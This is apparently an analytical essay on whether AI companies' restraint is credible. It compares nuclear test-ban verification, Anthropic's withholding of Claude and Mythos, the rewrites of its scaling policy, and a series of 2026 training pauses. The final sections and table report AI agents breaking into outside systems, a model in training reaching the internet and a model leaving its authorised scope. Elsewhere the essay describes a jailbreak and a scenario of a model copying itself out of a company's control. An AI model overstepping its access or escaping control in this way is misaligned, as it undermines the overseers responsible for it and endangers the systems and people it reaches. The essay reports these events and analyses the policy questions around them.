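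Preparation helped the talks move quickly, but so did the end of the Cold War and the fact that the United States had not tested since September 1992. Having a tested design spared negotiators one long argument, but it did not make the politics easy. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), an anniversary article from an international movement of physicians against nuclear weapons, reports that the Geneva conference could act only by consensus and ended its talks without reaching it, so the treaty went to the General Assembly.

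### A working network and a treaty not in force

The full monitoring system will have 337 stations and laboratories to record seismic waves, detect sound in the air and oceans, and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. More than 90 percent of it is ready, according to Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation preparing for the treaty. He spoke to the newspaper Kommersant in November 2026, in Chernenko's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* ("I am alarmed when states allow a return to nuclear testing").

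The network detected all six tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017, but this is weaker evidence that it would detect very small or muffled explosions. Decoupling is still a concern almost seventy years after Latter's calculation. President Trump has accused Russia and China of testing, which both deny. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports an American experiment to help detect the kind of test that China is alleged to be hiding.

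On-site inspections would help resolve such accusations, but they are available only once the treaty is in force. When Floyd gave his interview, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries were rehearsing an inspection in Namibia.

The treaty takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine ratifications are missing. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the nine countries. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed without ratifying, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, citing the need for parity with the United States.

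The US Senate had rejected the treaty in 1999, when opponents cited the reliability of the American arsenal and the limits of verification, even though monitoring had improved enormously since 1959. Better instruments can detect smaller tests, but a government that wants to keep the option of testing can always ask for a lower detection threshold.

Monitoring and restraint have both continued despite the political difficulties. Russia began operating the last of its 32 monitoring stations in December 2023, shortly after revoking its ratification, and it still sends their data to Vienna. Of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, fewer than 12 took place in the past three decades. It is uncertain how long this restraint will last, since the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing.

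### Limits of the comparison with AI

A nuclear explosion shakes the ground in other countries whether or not the tester cooperates. Training an AI model produces no comparable signal, so monitors would depend much more on access to data centres, chips or records. Deciding what to look for is also harder, because AI capabilities improve by degrees, whereas a nuclear explosion is a distinct event.

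Governments ran the nuclear tests and could stop them by order, but private companies do most frontier AI development, often competing with others in the same country. To repeat Kennedy's pledge, a president would first need the power to bind several firms, since a chief executive can make such a pledge only for their own company.

Software can also be copied, so a halt in training leaves more of the danger in place than a halt in nuclear testing did. A country that stopped testing kept its existing bombs but found it harder to develop new ones. A developer that stops training can likewise go on using its finished models, but a thief could copy them, which nobody could do with a nuclear arsenal.

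The Group of Scientific Experts worked for 17 years before negotiators needed its design, and the physics of an underground explosion did not change in that time. AI developers change their methods within months, so a monitoring system built around today's large training runs could miss whatever replaces them. Romney's overestimate took about a decade to correct, which would be a very long time in AI.

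An AI agreement may still repeat the pattern of the 1963 test ban. Negotiators in a hurry banned the tests they could verify, and weapons development continued underground. If an AI agreement covered only the largest training runs because those were the easiest to detect, developers would have a similar reason to shift to work it didn't cover.

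## Withholding a finished model: Claude in 2022 and Mythos in 2026

When an AI company finishes a model and keeps it off the market, outsiders may not even know that the model exists, and they have to take the company's word for what it has given up. The halt in large Soviet explosions was easier to verify because foreign seismographs could confirm it. Anthropic has held back a finished model at least twice. It said nothing publicly about delaying Claude in 2022 until the delay was over. In 2026 it announced Mythos, published a long account of what the model could do and let selected organisations use it.

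### Claude in 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not launch Claude until March 2023. It said that month that it had chosen to use the model for safety research first because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the time Claude launched, it was no longer so far ahead of what the public could already use.

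In its case study of language models, CSET compares this delay with OpenAI's release of GPT-4. OpenAI published a system card, a document describing a model's tests and risks. The card took work to produce and listed a good deal of bad behaviour by OpenAI's own product. CSET treats the card as a signal that OpenAI cared about safety and the delay as a signal of restraint. It classes the delay as an installment cost, one the sender keeps incurring, because Anthropic went without revenue for as long as it kept Claude off the market and could not offset the loss later.

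The label fits, although Anthropic could have ended its losses from waiting at any time by releasing Claude. It had made no public promise to wait, so it would have faced no penalty for changing its mind.

Timing is a bigger problem. Competitors learned of the delay only after it was over, so they could not have responded to it in 2022, and they did not slow down afterwards. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, the day Claude launched. Revealing a sacrifice late can still improve a company's reputation, but by then outsiders had little evidence of it besides the company's own account.

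A start-up of the racing type might well have held Claude back too, because it was not ready to sell anything. In the spring of 2022 Anthropic was about a year old and had no product on the market. Nobody yet knew how many people would pay for a chatbot, so the lost revenue looks larger in hindsight than it could have looked at the time.

The delay may have worked better as restraint than as a signal. Anthropic wanted to avoid starting a race to build chatbots, and no race began for some months, until OpenAI started one.

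### Mythos Preview, from February to June 2026

The second model, Claude Mythos Preview, became public partly by accident. A few weeks before the announcement, journalists reported on draft blog posts about it from a publicly accessible data store (Fortune, 2026). On 7 April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) introduced it as the company's most capable model so far, with a "striking leap" in its scores on many tests. According to the blog gu-log (2026), the card was 244 pages long, and Anthropic's own safety rules, its Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require it to withhold the model.

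Anthropic worried mainly about the model's skill at finding security weaknesses in software, so it offered Mythos Preview only through Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for defensive cybersecurity work. The programme was meant to let defenders repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. It began with about 40 organisations, and Fortune lists Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco among them. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post highly critical of the company, reports that an unauthorised group gained access on the day of the announcement.

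At the start of June, Anthropic gave roughly 150 more organisations access to Claude Mythos. Leodex's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to 150 orgs ahead of IPO filing* reports that Anthropic said its first partners had identified more than 10,000 critical vulnerabilities and that customers would get Mythos-class models within weeks. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners who already had the preview (Nolan, 2026). The two models differed mainly in their safeguards, and Fable 5's were meant to block dangerous cyber work.

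The public part of the delay therefore lasted nine weeks. Anthropic had withheld the model for longer, but before April outsiders could not have counted the time as a signal.

### What the delay cost

Amodei gave his own estimate on 21 October, in a reply on X to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised Anthropic over a leaked draft of an AI safety bill. Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had cost the company commercially and made AI safer. He wrote that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February and that releasing them to everyone would have been "much more economically rational". *“I take responsibility”* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his conclusion that the company "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

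The statement comes from a chief executive defending his record half a year later, and he gave no figure for lost sales. Anthropic would have spent part of the four months from February to June on testing and preparation anyway, so only the rest counts as delay due to restraint.

Some outside evidence suggests that the lead was real. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the model's test results, estimates that the model made more than eight months of progress in two months. If competitors had kept to the earlier pace, they would have needed about eight months to close that gap, and a four-month wait would have used up half the lead. They may also have sped up, in which case the wait used up more. According to CoinGape's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model*, Amodei later wrote that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so four months is a long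 time in this industry.

The company's finances show little sign of a sacrifice. Anthropic's revenue was running at $30 billion a year in April, and the company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. In late May, with Mythos still on restricted access, Anthropic overtook OpenAI as the most valuable AI start-up, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. These figures don't rule out a large loss, since Anthropic might have earned much more from an earlier release, but they suggest that it could easily afford the delay.

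Some of the delay might have happened without any concern for safety. Mythos was unusually large and expensive to run, so Anthropic might have struggled to serve it to millions of customers in April. Its competitors were also somewhat behind, which made waiting less risky. Customers without access to Mythos could still pay for Anthropic's other models, including its next best, Claude Opus 4.7, which it released in April. *Anthropic's Mythos Model* (bayesiansapien, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview beat Opus 4.7 on all 11 benchmarks used to compare them.

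In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions on Amodei's list had substantial costs, but he thinks other legitimate considerations, some of them not obvious to the public, forced several of those decisions. Mowshowitz's newsletter is often critical of Anthropic, so his acceptance is some evidence that the costs were real, though he had no private accounts to check them against.

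### How governments and competitors responded

The American government became interested in Mythos within days. Anthropic had been in a standoff with the Pentagon for months after refusing to lift restrictions on the use of its models. In mid-April Amodei met Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. bayesiansapien attributes the government's interest to the cyber capabilities that had led Anthropic to withhold the model. A few days after the meeting, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #165* that relations were improving "thanks in part to Mythos".

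It is hard to attribute this response to the withholding. A government that learns of a powerful new tool for finding software flaws will want to talk to its maker whether or not the tool is for sale. As a rough comparison, Anthropic also withheld the first Claude, published nothing about its capabilities at the time, and got no response. The two cases differ in too many ways to be conclusive, but they suggest that the capability evidence was the main reason for the response in April. Withholding may have made that evidence more striking, because companies seldom decline to sell their best product.

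The government's next step is better evidence of how much trust Anthropic had earned. On 12 June, three days after the general release, the White House imposed export controls that shut down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #173* that officials acted after Amazon told them about a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. They complained that Amodei had argued with them instead of switching the model off. Mowshowitz thought the alarm was mistaken, since the demonstration involved asking Fable to fix code and older models could easily find the same flaws.

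Whoever was right about the jailbreak, months of voluntary caution had not persuaded officials to accept Anthropic's judgement that the model was now safe to release. The caution may even have made them more sceptical, because Anthropic had spent nine weeks explaining why this class of model was too dangerous for the public, which made it harder to argue that the next one was safe.

Much less is known about other governments. Particle News reports that Anthropic offered restricted access to European governments and to ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. The offer was another action by Anthropic, the sender of the signal, so we can't infer from it what European officials concluded.

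There is also no good evidence that competing developers slowed down. Anthropic warned in June that rivals might release comparable models within 6 to 12 months without adequate safety measures. In October it said that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, according to Constantin. Anthropic has an interest in stressing Chinese progress because it campaigns for export controls on chips, but the claim gives at least some reason to doubt that its restraint would spread. In September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still argued that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

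Anthropic's filters against biological weapons are so strict that they block some legitimate research, and Amodei says that competitors sometimes take advantage of this caution by advertising their own models as more permissive. Other companies have adopted safety frameworks resembling Anthropic's, which he might count in favour of his strategy. Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that shared pressure from regulators could also have produced the resemblance.

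### Why a rival's warning looks manipulative

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, helps explain why competitors might ignore a warning like the one Anthropic gave with Mythos.

The model has two competing AI labs. Each lab has its own early warning system, and neither lab sees the other's evidence unless the other shares it. Each then decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to disclose its warning evidence to its rival.

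Both labs face the danger and might act together if disclosure made them both aware of it. But a lab also gains ground in the race if its rival becomes alarmed and slows down. The rival knows this and has to consider that the evidence may exaggerate the risk. A sincere warning may look the same as a manipulative one, and if the rival suspects manipulation, the evidence will not be enough to bring about joint action.

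The paper's first result is a "hysteresis trap", named for the tendency of a system to stay in one state after conditions have changed. Each lab has a threshold of risk above which it will act. The labs set these thresholds too high because they fear losing their place in the race, so even compelling warnings fail to trigger coordinated safety action.

The second result concerns selective disclosure. A lab that wants its warning taken seriously may be tempted to share only the most frightening evidence, but doing so can undermine trust in all the evidence labs share, including accurate evidence. A warning is most credible when the rival receiving it is close to verifying the evidence for itself.

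*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a different model to reach a conclusion similar to the first result. It considers a "warning shot", a limited disaster that everyone can see, so nobody has to wonder whether a competitor is exaggerating. Developers may then raise their estimate of the danger, but if the winner of the race takes nearly everything, the pressure to deploy first hardly changes. Under some conditions the race even speeds up. The warning shot helps only if it leads to changes in the payoffs, such as making developers liable for the harm they cause.

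### Does forgone revenue make a warning more believable?

A lab can respond to suspicion about its warning by giving up revenue to back it. If Anthropic gave up sales because of its test results, perhaps it believed them. Whether a rival should accept this depends on what a lab could gain by exaggerating, as an example with invented numbers illustrates.

Suppose that withholding a model costs a lab 6 in revenue, and that the lab gains 8 if its rival believes the warning and slows down. A lab with inflated evidence would come out 2 ahead, so withholding the model doesn't show that a lab's evidence is genuine. If the rival's slowdown is worth only 4, the lab with inflated evidence would lose 2 and have no reason to withhold. A lab with genuine evidence might still withhold its model, because it also avoids the harm that a release would do, including harm to its own business. If it values avoiding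 that harm at 5, it comes out 3 ahead. In this case, forgoing revenue distinguishes the honest lab from the dishonest one.

Publicity can undo the separation. If an alarming announcement also brings the inflating lab attention worth 3, its net cost falls from 6 to 3. That is less than the 4 it gains from its rival's slowdown, so it comes out ahead again.

Verification has the opposite effect. In the first case, the slowdown is worth 8 and there is no publicity. An even chance that the rival will check the evidence, find it inflated and carry on reduces the average gain to 4, so exaggeration is no longer worthwhile. With the publicity included, the chance of exposure would have to be above 62.5 percent to deter exaggeration, assuming that exposure did not reduce the value of the publicity.

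Lost revenue makes a warning more credible only if it exceeds everything the sender could gain by exaggerating. Outsiders know neither amount for Mythos. Persuading every competitor to wait would probably have been worth more to the leading company than nine weeks of sales from one model, so a suspicious rival had reason to give the lost revenue less weight.

Project Glasswing probably did more for the warning's credibility than the lost revenue did. Its members could try the model on their own software and check whether the flaws it found were real. The members included Microsoft and Amazon, which have large AI businesses of their own. Amazon told the White House about the jailbreak, and officials acted on that report over Anthropic's objections. They seem to have given more weight to a company that had examined the model than to the developer's assurances.

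A direct competitor can check such a warning most easily once it has built a similar model and can run the same tests, but by then it also has one to sell. A leading developer that waits for rivals to confirm its evidence may therefore lose most of its lead before they can.

More credibility would not remove the first obstacle in the model either. A rival could believe everything in the system card and still not act because its threshold for acting was too high. Even a rival that acted on the warning might have kept training, because the warning concerned what attackers could do with a released model. Anthropic kept developing new models while it withheld Mythos, so a competitor that followed its example would at most have delayed a release.

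### The charge that withholding is publicity

Calling a model too dangerous to release is also excellent advertising. Amodei was leading research at OpenAI in 2019, when it initially withheld its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to generate convincing fake text. Tech Trenches compares the Mythos announcement with that episode and argues that Anthropic's warnings in 2026 were repeatedly issued around the time of a product launch or a financing event. For example, the company filed confidentially for its stock market listing on 1 June, expanded Project Glasswing the next day and released Fable 5 a week later.

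The blogger concedes that there is no proof the timing was deliberate. The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic launched products and raised money so often in 2026 that almost any announcement would have fallen near a launch or a funding round. The fact that Anthropic benefited is more telling. Invitations gave large companies early experience of a product they might later buy, and The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model* describes the June release as Anthropic's way of earning money from Mythos-class capabilities, at twice the price. Withholding the model in April did not prevent any of this, and may have helped by building suspense.

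Other evidence fits the publicity theory less well. A company interested only in attention could have got most of it in the first week or two, then released the model with a few reassuring filters. As with Gorbachev's moratorium, the later weeks are harder to explain as publicity, although the cost of running Mythos could also explain them. The partners also had real work to do. If the figure of 10,000 critical vulnerabilities is even roughly right, a head start for defenders was worth having, and Anthropic could not have given them one while selling the same tool to everyone else.

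Anthropic's prospectus also gives some reason to doubt that restraint was mainly a pitch to investors. It contains many warnings about AI, but prospectuses have to disclose risks. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz reads it as playing down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If Anthropic thought that sacrifices like the Mythos delay impressed shareholders, it would probably have emphasized them in the prospectus.

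The two motives can easily coexist, and a competitor only needs to know whether a company of the racing type would have done the same, not how much each motive contributed. Such a company quite possibly would have restricted access for nine weeks if it had other models on sale, heavy press coverage and a rising valuation. A longer delay would have been harder to explain as publicity, as would one that let a competitor overtake Anthropic while the model sat unused. Anthropic could also have let an independent evaluator record in February whether the model was ready to sell and whether the company had enough chips to serve it, so outsiders could later work out how much of the delay was a choice.

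## The promise to pause in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Six weeks before announcing Mythos, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and withdrew the policy's best-known promise. The company had tried to tie its own hands in September 2023 by promising to stop building or releasing more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

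In the policy's first version, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. It put its own Claude 2 at level 2, for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but could not yet cause a catastrophe, defined roughly as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that test for early signs of self-replication.

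Each level had its own safeguards. Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic had to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so well that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal them and governments could do so only at significant expense. It could release such a model only after experts had tried and failed to get catastrophic help from it. If its ability to build models outpaced its ability to meet these requirements, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic called the pause commitment perhaps the most notable part of its scaling policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to British government policy.

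Anthropic's board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps choose the directors. The company had to publish any change before it took effect, but no outsider had a veto. Anthropic also ran the tests and decided whether a model had crossed a threshold. The penalty for breaking the promise would mostly have been damage to the company's reputation. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund think that releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have brought significant public scrutiny and possibly regulatory intervention.

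A company that wants to escape such a promise can break it or amend it first, and will choose whichever harms it less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company gains 5 by going ahead without the safeguards, loses 10 if it openly breaks the promise, and loses 3 if it amends the policy beforehand. It amends the policy, goes ahead and ends up 2 better off. The large penalty for a breach doesn't deter the company from going ahead unless it would also lose more than 5 by amending the policy.

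Anthropic amended the policy several times before 2026. After the first year, it reported some small lapses, including finishing a round of tests three days late, and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it activated its level 3 safeguards, it decided that those safeguards did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic gave technical reasons for all of this, and a three-day delay hardly matters, but a competitor reading the list could see how easily the company could revise its own constraints.

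### How the form spread

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both tied safeguards to capability thresholds. At a summit in Seoul that month, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish such frameworks, to define the point at which risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. The signatories included Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models.

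Williams and Freund counted 11 companies besides Anthropic with similar frameworks by early 2026. Anthropic (2026) lists this among the policy's successes. It is weaker as evidence of which companies are cautious, because the thresholds were some way off when most companies signed, and a racing developer could sign almost as easily as a cautious one. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, but Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that regulation has not come close to requiring a pause under given circumstances.

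Companies have an uneven record on an earlier set of voluntary promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) used public disclosures to score 16 companies on eight commitments that the White House first secured in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over 50 percent. On protecting model weights, which was central to Anthropic's level 3 safeguards, the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero. A company that scored zero may have had security measures it didn't disclose, but a rival still couldn't tell whether its promise was sincere.

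### What a competitor clause tells a rival

In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself an exception to its promise to pause only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. It also excluded other companies' models from the baseline for judging its own, to avoid a race to the bottom.

Version 2.0, of October 2024, had a broader exception. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer were to "pass, or be on track to imminently pass" a threshold without "equivalent" measures. Anthropic would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to act. OpenAI adopted a comparable provision in April 2025 and said it would publicly acknowledge any such adjustment.

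A clause like this can make a promise easier to believe. In the payoffs used at the start, a developer that restrains itself while its rival races gets 0, the worst outcome, so even a cautious developer would be tempted to break an unconditional promise of restraint. The clause releases the developer from its promise in that case. It also gives a cautious rival a reason to keep its own safeguards, since lowering them could release everyone else.

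The company invoking the clause decides whether its conditions hold, using its own guess about what competitors are building in private. If two companies have such clauses, each has to worry that the other is about to invoke its own, which puts them back in the assurance game they started in. More competitors make this worse. If each of five rivals had an independent 10 percent chance of crossing a threshold without equivalent safeguards, there would be a 41 percent chance that at least one did.

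METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and helped devise these policies, had recommended an escape clause in 2023, on the condition that any company using it tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. Few companies would want to announce that, so the condition would have discouraged them from using the clause. Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea, now thinks it relied on overestimates of both what tests could prove and how much policymakers would care.

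### Version 3.0 and the delays that remain

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 24 February 2026 separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its level 3 protections against chemical and biological weapons in any case. The stronger security needed to stop well-resourced states from stealing a model is now a recommendation for the industry.

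Anthropic replaced the pause promise with two kinds of publication. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public safety goals, which the company says are "not hard commitments". In a Risk Report, due every three to six months, Anthropic explains how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it is going ahead with them. If the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose, the board and the Trust must approve the report. The company ruled out this comparison with competitors in 2023 but can now use it, provided it does so openly.

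Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances involving "highly capable" models. For now, that term means models that could make it possible to achieve two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
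| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay until its own safety measures are at least as good overall |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
| Several developers are close together and at least one lacks strong safeguards | No promise to delay |

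The last row describes a situation that falls in the gap between Anthropic's scenarios. It is probably the most likely one, given Amodei's view that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

Williams and Freund point out that the default has changed. Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards, which it could relax if competitors did not match them. Now it starts with weaker ones and will go further only if others do or if it has a clear lead. Developers that all wait for evidence of one another's restraint may never begin to restrain themselves, even though the two arrangements can look equivalent. Even a willing company would find it hard to get "strong evidence" about its competitors' unreleased models without some form of inspection. Karnofsky sees these provisions as a way of signalling intentions and expects little good or harm from them.

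### Anthropic's reasons and the replies

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite. The first was that tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. The company had activated its level 3 safeguards because it could no longer show that the biological risk was low. Nine months later, after a laboratory trial, it still could not show that the risk was high. The second reason was that the political climate had turned against regulation. The third was that the higher levels might require measures that no company could take alone. The RAND Corporation judged that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

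Karnofsky adds that the promise was distorting the company's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced a pause, and he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models had not. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but outsiders can't easily check. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. Crossing that threshold would have required the company to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk, a requirement that version 3.0 removed.

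The policy describes a collective action problem, but Karnofsky does not see the race as a coordination problem. He believes that some companies not far behind would see a competitor's pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning". Those companies would be racing types, and no promise by Anthropic would change what they did. He adds that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw, so a company that stopped alone might lose the influence it hoped to gain. He can imagine circumstances that would justify a unilateral pause, but doubts that anyone could define them well enough in advance to commit to pausing.

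Williams and Freund accept much of this and prefer honesty to a promise that the company would not keep. But they think a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and that a report admitting high risk while justifying release will not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new disclosures. They argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should push harder for it.

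Karnofsky's best answer to the point about a credible pause is that regulators would have dismissed a pause as a false alarm while the evidence was so ambiguous. He may be right, but that is also a reason to want independent evidence, because a warning based on Anthropic's own tests is easier to dismiss than one based on outside tests.

### The price of withdrawing the promise

Audience costs should have made this promise hard to drop. Some people did lose trust in Anthropic and complained that it had let the commitment seem firmer than it was. Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for that impression. He started pushing for the change in February 2025 and needed a year to get it through, so there was friction inside the company.

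A financial penalty for the rewrite is hard to find. A later funding round valued Anthropic at $965 billion. The company went public on 19 November and reached a valuation of $2 trillion on its first day before settling at around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. These figures reflect far more than one policy, so they cannot rule out a penalty from investors or customers, but any penalty was too small to stand out. Regulators also had no obvious breach to punish, since Anthropic addresses its legal duties in a separate compliance document.

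Part of the explanation may be that the audience had never fully believed the promise. Williams and Freund had thought it unlikely that Anthropic would actually pause. A commenter under Karnofsky's post had expected the company to weaken its commitments, and was more upset by Karnofsky's attitude to government regulation. If outsiders had already discounted the promise, withdrawing it would do Anthropic little harm, but the promise would also have reassured few competitors.

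### The gap after prevention fails

Even a company that kept its promise to pause would need to know what others would do if a dangerous model escaped or a serious attack took place. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that existing frameworks focus on preventing harm and leave the joint response to it largely unplanned. For example, a model might copy itself out of a company's control but be unable to improve itself, so nobody would be sure how dangerous it was. Developers and governments might then start seriously discussing a joint response only during the emergency.

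Mengesha attributes the gap to incentives, because everyone benefits from preparation but only the few companies that have to slow down or maintain spare capacity pay for it. Uncertainty makes this worse. In experiments modelled on climate change, players who did not know where the catastrophic threshold was stopped contributing enough to avoid it, even though they preferred to cooperate. Anthropic had trouble deciding whether its models had crossed a threshold, which suggests that AI developers face a similar problem.

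The paper proposes a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file dated plans stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would look for gaps and incompatible plans. Companies might also post bonds, which they would lose if their triggers occurred and they failed to act.

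A bond would make a promise costly to break, and a dated filing would make it harder to revise unnoticed. Someone would still have to decide whether a trigger had occurred, and companies would have a strong incentive to choose vague triggers. Mengesha regards competitor clauses as the right kind of conditional and transparent mechanism, but notes that the existing ones only loosen commitments. A registry could include clauses that oblige companies to add safeguards when a competitor does.

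### Was the promise cheap talk?

If the policy had been only talk, we would expect it to have changed very little inside Anthropic. Karnofsky credits it with making the company's models harder to jailbreak for help with chemical and biological weapons, because a public goal required busy teams with other priorities to cooperate. He is not a neutral source, but the resulting filters do exist.

Anthropic met the level 3 standard at what it calls a reasonable cost. It withdrew the promise to pause before reaching the levels at which it expected trouble, so the promise was never tested when it would have been hard to keep. Karnofsky says that a substantial voluntary pause was not a core goal of these policies. A competitor that took the 2023 wording literally would have expected more restraint than the people behind the idea did.

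A more generous reading is that Anthropic deserves to keep some credibility because it revised the promise openly when its assumptions failed. This argument is stronger if the company had stated those assumptions beforehand. METR had done so in 2023, but the first version of Anthropic's policy made an exception only for an extreme emergency, and the broader clause came a year later. Revising openly still earns Anthropic some credibility, because a racing developer could have left the promise in place and kept judging its models to be just below the threshold. But such a developer might equally have preferred to make a revision that looked principled early on, rather than an embarrassing one at the last moment, which is one of the reasons Karnofsky gives for Anthropic's timing.

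Independent evaluators could help decide between these readings by examining the records from early 2026. If they found that Anthropic's models had already crossed a threshold that the company said they had not, the rewrite would look like a way to avoid pausing. The company's record on its new goals is less informative. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed a goal on testing its safeguards in October 2026, almost three months early. But it had chosen a goal it thought it could reach and judged the result itself, and a company racing its competitors might well have done the same.

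In November Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed early training of its next one by six weeks, although its old promise no longer required it to. This is some evidence that withdrawing the promise was not a decision to race regardless of the risk. Amodei (2026) also writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He gives no threshold, so outsiders could not tell when the company ought to stop.

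If competitors adopted strong safeguards, or a law imposed them on everyone, Anthropic would no longer have its main reason for withdrawing the promise. Its response would be the most revealing evidence of whether it had meant the promise. If it had, it should be willing to make the promise again, preferably in a form that its own board could not amend.

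## The training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic's six-week delay was the last of several pauses in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped parts of their work during the summer, after their models had got into other organisations' computer systems, and OpenAI stopped again in September. Rivals had to judge whether a company was pausing out of restraint or just to make repairs. Anthropic says no incident prompted its November delay, so that delay could be better evidence of its intentions, but outsiders could do little to check it.

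The pauses affected different stages of a model's development. In pretraining, a new model is trained on a very large dataset to predict text. In reinforcement learning (RL), it then attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards success. Inference means running the trained model, for customers or inside the company.

| Pause | What stopped | What continued | Length | Stated trigger | Who could confirm it |
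|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | RL on its latest models intended for release | Training outside this category, except its largest planned run | Two weeks | Break-ins by its agents in July, and a new model's possible hacking ability | OpenAI staff |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned RL run | Smaller training runs | Until 28 August | As above | OpenAI staff |
| Anthropic, summer | Some cybersecurity tests and higher-risk RL | Other training | Several weeks | Models reached outside systems during tests | Anthropic staff and, for the tests, outside partners |
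| OpenAI, 20 September | Training, evaluation and inference with tools for its most capable models | Work without tools, and services for customers | 11 days, until 1 October | A model in training reached the internet | OpenAI staff |
| OpenAI, reported 28 September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of existing models | No end date | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Anyone could see that it did not appear, but not why |
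| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next frontier model | Other research and sales | At least six weeks, until January 2027 | No incident; a higher standard of security and alignment | Anthropic staff |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | General release of new frontier models | Sales of existing models | Until it can detect misuse better | Weak detection of misuse | Anyone can see releases, but Anthropic decides when the hold ends |

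### Pauses after an incident

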